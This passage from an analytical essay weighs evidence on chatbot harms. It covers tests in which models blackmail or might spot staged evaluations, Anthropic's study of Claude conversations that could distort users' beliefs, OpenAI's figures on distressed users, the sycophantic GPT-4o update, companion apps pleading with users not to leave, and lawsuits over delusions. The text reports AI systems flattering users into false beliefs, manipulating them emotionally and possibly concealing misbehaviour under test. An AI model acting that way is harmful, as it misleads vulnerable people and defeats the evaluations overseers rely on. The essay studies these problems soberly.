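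He also worried that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to show the deception researchers wanted to study, and he compared those researchers to doctors who can experiment only on mice. The false reviewers in the British test suggest that this is much less true now.

The critics and Karnofsky make the same kind of objection, that a test provides little evidence if safe and dangerous models would get similar results. The critics argue that a harmless model may blackmail Kyle because it is playing along with the story. Say you start with a 10 percent estimate that a model is dangerous. If a harmless model would blackmail him 80 percent of the time and a dangerous one 96 percent of the time, blackmail should raise your estimate only to about 12 percent. Karnofsky argues that a dangerous model may pass a test by recognising that it is being tested. If every safe model passes and 90 percent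 of dangerous ones do too, a pass should lower your estimate from 10 percent only to about 9 percent. If only 20 percent of dangerous models could pass, it would fall to about 2 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a test scenario shouldn't push the model into misbehaving, and that the model shouldn't be able to tell it is a scenario. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research in staged tests of four models. How reassuring this is depends largely on whether a model inclined to sabotage would have recognized that the tests were staged. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of this kind as "still nascent", and notes that they have to establish what a model will do given the chance, which is harder than establishing what it can do.

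The incidents have made realistic tests harder to run. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI has committed to running its hacking tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. This protects people like the software maintainer, who never agreed to take part in an experiment, but it also makes the tests less realistic and gives models another reason to suspect that they're in a simulation.

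## Records of everyday use and reports of harm

AI companies hold records of many conversations in which users wanted help with their own lives and there was no test for the models to recognise. These records can show roughly how often something worrying happens in ordinary use. They are much less useful for showing whether the chatbot caused it, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared without one.

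### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors work elsewhere. The four looked for conversations that might lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this being "situationally disempowered". A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values isn't disempowered in this sense, though he has very little power.

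The researchers mostly measured the potential for these effects, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values. If a user thinks the government is following him and Claude agrees, the conversation could distort his beliefs. If he keeps asking Claude whether he is a good person and accepts its answers, they could replace his own judgement. If Claude writes his break-up message and he sends it unchanged, he may have done something he wouldn't have chosen to do.

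A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where these questions hardly arise, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from summaries that a model had written about groups of similar conversations. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
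|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Programming lowers the overall rate, because it made up about 40 percent of use and almost never raised the problem. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion of some kind.

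These rates are per conversation, not per person. A thousand worrying conversations could come from a thousand users who had one each, or from fifty users who had twenty each. The second case would be much closer to the brain in a jar, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell the two apart because they looked at each conversation separately.

More than 95 percent of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is weak evidence that the model identifies severe cases well. A rater who always answered "mild" would also be within one level unless the human had answered "severe". The first filter also wrongly discarded a little over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

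A harder problem is that the rater knows the user's situation only from what the user wrote. Suppose a woman tells Claude that her manager is reading her private email, and Claude agrees that he probably is. Some managers do this, and the rater can't find out whether hers does. If Claude calls a user's partner abusive, that might be a rash judgement or the first accurate description the user has heard. The ratings are probably most reliable for claims that are almost certainly false, such as a user's claim to be a time traveller.

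Anthropic was also using its own model to study its own product. In a 2026 pilot, it analyzed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for Stanford and Oxford. This lets outsiders choose some of the questions, though the company still holds the data.

### What the users asked for

In some of the most severe conversations, users cited mundane events, such as technical glitches, as evidence that people were following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Other users said they were prophets, and Claude agreed. Claude rarely invented claims outright. The distortion came mostly from sycophancy, and users then built on what Claude had endorsed. In most of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, this potential grew as the conversation went on.

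Anthropic stresses that these users "are not being passively manipulated". They asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and Claude answered. This counts against the picture of an AI that pushes people towards beliefs of its own choosing, but it is only partly reassuring, because giving people what they ask for can still harm them.

The researchers also looked for signs that something had actually gone wrong. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users seemed to have taken on a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018 percent, or about 270, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

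Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. But some users may have exaggerated or made up what they did, which would make the figures too high.

Users' ratings show why this is hard to correct. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Approval was below average when users had acted against their values, presumably because many of them noticed and regretted it. But it was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, since people who don't know they are wrong have no reason to complain.

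This doesn't prove that users prefer distortion, because only some people rate their conversations, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody saw how the same user would have reacted to a more sceptical reply. In the same sample, worrying conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The models, the people who left ratings, or their willingness to discuss personal matters may have changed.

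Training on approval could make the problem worse, but it doesn't have to. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented messages designed to get it to take over the user's judgement. The replies that a standard reward model scored highest were about as likely to do this as the rest. Raw thumbs-up data would probably have favoured the worse replies, but this reward model had also been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness.

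The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes more recent figures on a milder problem, from an Anthropic study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9 percent of conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The study's classifier counted things like praise out of proportion to an idea's merit, so these percentages aren't comparable with the rates of severe distortion.

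### Counting people in distress

OpenAI counts people as well as messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimates that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer put the number of weekly users at that time at more than 800 million, which gives

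$$800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0007 = 560{,}000$$

people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of emotional attachment. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

A very small error in the detection could change these numbers a great deal. Let $p$ be the true share of users with such signs, $s$ the share of them that the system catches, and $f$ the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

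$$sp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose 0.02 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users. It would flag 0.018 percent of users correctly and 0.05 percent by mistake, which adds up to about the 0.07 percent OpenAI reported. Nearly three quarters of the 560,000 people would be false alarms. If the system instead made no false alarms and missed half the real cases, the true number would be about 1.1 million.

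These error rates are invented, and OpenAI gave none with the estimate. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and compares this to screening for a rare disease. Even clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in such conversations agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Even an exact count wouldn't show that ChatGPT had made anybody ill. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is only one cause of psychosis. If the same rate held among ChatGPT's users, about 2.7 million of them would have it, so all 560,000 could have been ill without ChatGPT. The figure is better evidence that many people in a fragile state are talking to a chatbot, which makes its replies to them important.

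Those replies can improve. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations and used an automated grader to check their replies against the company's guidelines. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the guidelines 27 percent of the time, and the October version 92 percent. OpenAI created the test, the guidelines and the grader itself, but the improvement is large.

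### Four days of a flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg described a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry, which it supplied.

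OpenAI had unintentionally made ChatGPT sycophantic. It had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It didn't measure how much each change contributed.

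OpenAI had also tested the update before release. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

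Asking people whether they like a model's answers is a poor way to find out whether it has become too eager to please. In its first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

By the first Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The quick recovery is encouraging, but the flattery was very crude. If the update had made GPT-4o only a little more agreeable, fewer people would have complained, and many might have thought it an improvement.

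### Companion apps and goodbyes

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT may become someone's main company by accident, whereas companion apps sell company, often through characters who act as friends or lovers. Many of these apps earn more if people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what the apps do when somebody tries to leave.

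They tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times for each app and read the replies. On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies used what they classed as emotional manipulation, from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did it. (Counting Flourish, the overall figure is about 31 percent.)

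The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some characters claimed that they would suffer if the user left, or hinted at something interesting still to come. A few described grabbing the user by the arm. The categories are fairly broad, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a possessive reply may have come from a character somebody had written to be possessive. That would make it harder to show that the company intended the tactic, though the user would read the same reply either way.

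Only 11.5 to 23 percent of conversations included a goodbye in records from Flourish, an earlier experiment and the older chatbot Cleverbot. If the rate is the same in the other five apps, the tactics would appear in roughly 4 to 9 percent of conversations. Long conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, so the most devoted users would probably see the tactics more often.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. On average, those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98. A character that pretended to seize people by the arm kept them for 63 seconds, and one that begged them not to leave kept them for 42.

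People mostly stayed because they were curious or angry rather than because they enjoyed it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of these messages, and about three quarters of those people had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

The tactics clearly work, but the effect was small. The most effective one delayed people by less than a minute and a half, and nobody could stay for more than ten extra minutes. These people had used the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. Somebody who has talked to the same character every night for a year may find it much harder to leave, or may have learned to ignore the pleading. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that relied on them might lose customers.

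### Delusions that grew in conversation

A medical case report can sometimes show how a belief develops over weeks, which statistics can't. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and three colleagues in San Francisco describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the conversations and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and assured her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic drugs.

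Three months later, she became ill again. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed a prescribed stimulant and continued to use chatbots intensively. Any of these might have caused the relapse, and stimulants and lack of sleep may have contributed to the first episode too. The records of what the chatbot wrote to her can't establish whether she would have stayed well if it had gently told her that her brother could not be reached.

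In a much milder episode, a user of the forum LessWrong who calls himself blaked fell in love with a chatbot character after several days of talking to it. He described the experience in *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, published in January 2023. He had been condescending about language models at first. The character debated the ethics of her confinement with him, and he thought he might have let her out if she had been a truly powerful AI.

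He describes something like an unplanned AI-box game in which the gatekeeper knew roughly how the machine worked. His account suggests that technical knowledge doesn't reliably protect people. But it is one man's story about himself, told on a forum where the AI-box games were famous, and their fame may have influenced both the conversations and how he remembered them. He also got out quickly and was soon writing critically about what had happened.

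Some of the most serious reports have led to lawsuits. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, one of the companies whose apps De Freitas and colleagues later tested, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot character and that the company was responsible for his death. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would be enough to win, so the ruling didn't determine whether the chatbot had caused his death. In January 2026, the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle, which left that question undecided.

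Another case is closer to the "brain in a jar" scenario. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI. Her son had killed her and then himself that August. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief in a conspiracy against him, treated his mother as part of it and encouraged him to trust nobody except ChatGPT. He had posted videos of some of the conversations online, so part of what ChatGPT wrote is documented, but the claim that it caused the killing is an allegation.

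OpenAI reported in 2026 that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Coordination allows similar lawsuits to be managed together and is not a ruling on whether their claims are true.

### Illness that came first

Companies and many psychiatrists can instead explain such cases by saying that the person was already ill or about to become ill. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when many people also use chatbots. People have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot through the night, so heavy use could be a symptom.

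Prior illness must explain some cases, and press reports describe Suzanne Adams's son as having had years of trouble before he started using ChatGPT. But prior illness doesn't rule out a contribution from the chatbot, just as having a peanut allergy doesn't rule out peanuts as the cause of a reaction. Unlike a television, a chatbot can also answer a user who asks whether a newsreader is sending him messages, and it may say yes.

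In the record of Claude conversations, signs of distorted beliefs or regretted actions were more common when users seemed more vulnerable, attached or dependent. This fits both explanations. Vulnerable people may be easier to harm, but a person who is already deluded will also look more vulnerable to a rater and say more things that sound like signs of harm. Better evidence would come from following people who have never been ill and comparing heavy users with similar people who rarely use chatbots. A company could also give randomly chosen users a model trained to question unlikely beliefs more firmly, and see whether fewer of them come to harm than other users.

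### A heavy user's situation

A man who lives alone might talk to a chatbot for eight hours a day, using it to get his news, draft his messages and keep him company in the evening. His situation would share some of what makes the full "brain in a jar" scenario so disturbing, because one machine would supply a large share of what he reads, tailor it to him and remember what he liked.

The chatbot doesn't control the rest of the man's world. His sister phones on Sundays, his gas bill shows the real amount, and if the chatbot tells him that the corner shop has closed, he can walk past and see that it's open. He can also close the chat window. A brain in a vat could do none of this, and a controller as weak as a chatbot could not keep up a false world for long if the man kept using these checks.

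The chatbot is in some ways more isolated than he is. If he thinks his neighbour is spying on him, it probably knows about the neighbour only from what he has typed. He chooses its inputs, it sends a tidier version of them back, and he may take this for independent confirmation. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that the neighbour is spying. He assumes that the chatbot is nine times as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, and that each reply is independent. After it has agreed three times, his odds become

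$$\frac{1}{99} \times 9^3 = \frac{729}{99} \approx 7.4,$$

or a probability of about 88 percent. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him anyway, the replies contain no evidence about the neighbour, and he should still think that the chance is 1 percent. Nobody has lied to him about anything it knew. He has made most of the false world himself, with help.

His sister would be a better source because she can meet the neighbour, and because she might disagree. Suppose that each person he talks to in a week has a 30 percent chance of challenging his theory, independently of the others. If he sees six people, the chance that nobody challenges it is

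$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12.$$

If he sees only his sister, the figure is 0.7, and if he stops answering her calls, it is 1. It rises because he has lost the people who might have corrected him, not because the chatbot has become more persuasive. Each week without them gives the theory more time to grow.

He might lose them for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as bereavement or a move to a new city. The theory can also drive people away, especially if it comes to include the sister. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the user's other support had collapsed in about a quarter of the 3,850 Claude conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence, or roughly 1 in 1,600 of all the conversations they examined. Most of the other dependent users still had some support, though often with gaps.

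Isolation also makes leaving a weaker safeguard. The man can still close the window, but if the chatbot is the only one he talks to, closing it leaves him alone. Message limits or the loss of an old conversation distressed some of the dependent users. The two other safeguards, independent sources and people who disagree, also help only if he consults them, and he may see no reason to if he thinks the chatbot understands him better than other people do.

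A company could notice some of this from the outside, but its systems may check one message at a time. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and could miss a pattern that develops over weeks. OpenAI has said it needs to improve its safeguards in long conversations, and it describes recognising a risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

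None of this requires a controller with a purpose. Nobody at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to encourage people's worst impulses, and the model didn't need a plan of its own to do so. Companion apps are less innocent, since a company that profits from longer conversations has a reason to keep a character that pleads with users to stay, even if the company didn't write the pleas. The man with the theory about his neighbour could come to the same harm with either kind of product. His neighbour would be no safer if neither the chatbot nor its maker was aiming at anything, though it wouldn't then count as deception.

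Whether ordinary safeguards keep working would depend greatly on the chatbot's intent. A chatbot that agrees too readily might change its answers as soon as the man pasted in a message from his sister or mentioned his own doubts. A system that was trying to keep him deceived would prepare him for her objections, explain them away and perhaps suggest that he stop calling her. The complaint in the Adams case alleges something like the second pattern, but a model that simply went along with a frightened man's suspicions of his mother could have written much the same replies.
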